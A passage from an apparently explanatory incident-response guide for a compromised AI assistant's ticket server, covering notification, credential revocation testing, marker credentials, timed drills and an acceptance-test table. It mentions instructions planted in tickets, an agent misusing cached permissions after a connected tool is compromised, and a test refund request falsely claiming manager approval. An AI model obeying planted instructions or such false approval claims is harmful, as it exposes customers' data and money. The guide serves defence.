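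6. Notify the people affected. If a fifth of the assistant's 1,000,000 daily requests use the ticket server, it handled about 150,000 during those 18 hours. The attacker could also have read older tickets, so the company can't limit its warning to recent customers. It should also report the package to the registry and check its legal deadlines, such as the 72 hours that EU law generally allows for telling the data-protection regulator.
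7. Watch for reuse. The company sets an alarm for any attempt to use the old credentials and keeps it for at least a year, since attackers may store or sell what they steal.

These steps can overlap, so one person can copy the server while another prepares the list of credentials. But if the ticket system's log shows someone using the token from an unknown address, staff should revoke the token immediately, even if they haven't finished copying the evidence.

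The tickets also need repair, because any instructions planted in them would survive the rebuild. Staff should hide every ticket that the server created or changed after 16:00 on Monday until somebody has reviewed it. If the attacker used the token directly, staff should also hide any ticket changed with it until it has been reviewed.

### Why removing the cause isn't enough

Deleting a malicious package or a leaked key doesn't remove programs the package has already downloaded or invalidate credentials somebody has already copied. Aqua Security, Cline and LiteLLM all left credentials working after discovering a leak, and attackers later returned to each.

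Leaked credentials often keep working for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of leaked credentials that had worked in 2022 still worked when retested in January 2026, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier. GitGuardian says teams avoid replacing credentials because they fear outages. The company sells tools for this problem, but its repeated test is better evidence than a survey. Giving each component its own credentials would reduce the fear, because replacing one could interrupt only that component.

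An attacker may also have created new ways in. Staff should compare every account, key, scheduled job and MCP server entry with the company's records, and disable anything that appeared after 16:00 on Monday unless an employee can explain it.

### Proving that old credentials fail

A message saying that somebody has revoked a credential doesn't prove that it no longer works. If the company has to revoke 20 credentials and has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one survives is 1 - 0.98^20, or about 33%. The company should therefore test all of them:

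- Before revoking anything, staff list every credential the component could read and keep a sealed copy of each for the test.
- After revocation, they use each old credential to send a harmless read request to every service that accepted it. They do this from inside and outside the company's network.
- Only an explicit rejection of the credential counts as a pass. A timeout proves nothing, and a message such as "permission denied" may mean that the service still recognises the credential.
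- They send the same request with the new credential. If that fails too, the test itself may be broken.
- They test sessions and temporary tokens that began before the revocation. A database connection, for example, may stay open after the password changes.
- They repeat the test a day later and after any restoration from a backup, which could bring back an old password.

Automated scanners can't do all of this, because GitGuardian estimates that about 46% of critical secrets have no validity check from the service that issued them. The affected company knows which of its services accepted each credential, so it can write the missing tests itself. Once every test has passed, staff should destroy the sealed copies.

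ASD's ACSC describes a similar danger with stored permissions. In its example, an agent that sorts support tickets checks permissions only when it starts. After an attacker compromises a connected scheduling tool, the agent keeps relying on the result of that check and can use sensitive account functions. Staff should therefore also restart any program that stores permissions and confirm that its next request triggers a new check.

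### Acceptance tests

A *marker credential* is a fake key that gives no access. The company puts one beside the real credentials on each component's machine and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. No legitimate program needs the key, so an attempt almost certainly means somebody has copied it. An attacker who uses only the real credentials won't set off the alarm, so the machine may be compromised even if no alarm has gone off.

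In a *timed revocation drill*, the assessor names a component without warning, and staff revoke every credential an attacker could have taken from it. The clock stops when tests show that none of the old credentials work. In October 2026 an attacker was testing stolen cloud logins about three hours after LiteLLM noticed the malicious release, so one hour would be a reasonable target for cloud credentials. The company should practise in a copy of the system first and then run the drill on live credentials, because the copy may not include a forgotten program that still needs the old password.

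| Test | Pass |
|---|---|
| Use a component's marker credential from another network | The login fails, and an employee gets an alarm naming the component within five minutes |
| Connect from each component to an unlisted test site | The proxy blocks the connection and logs the attempt |
| Send an invented customer record to an approved destination that doesn't need it | A check blocks the record or raises an alarm |
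| Change a log entry from the component's account | The log system refuses, and the original entry remains |
| Request a refund with a message claiming that a manager has approved it | The payment system holds the refund until an employee approves it |
| Run the revocation drill | Every old credential fails within the target time, and the replacements work |
| Rebuild one component on an empty machine | The hashes match the approved versions, and the component passes its usual tests |

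Most companies should expect to fail the third test at first, because a list of approved destinations doesn't control what a component sends to them. If a company can't inspect the content, it should remove the component's access either to sensitive data or to that destination.

An assessment is complete when every component in the inventory has a recorded result for each test, or a written reason the test doesn't apply. Each failure also needs an owner, a deadline and a successful retest. If the company accepts a risk instead of fixing it, the record should name the person who accepted it and the data an attacker could still reach.
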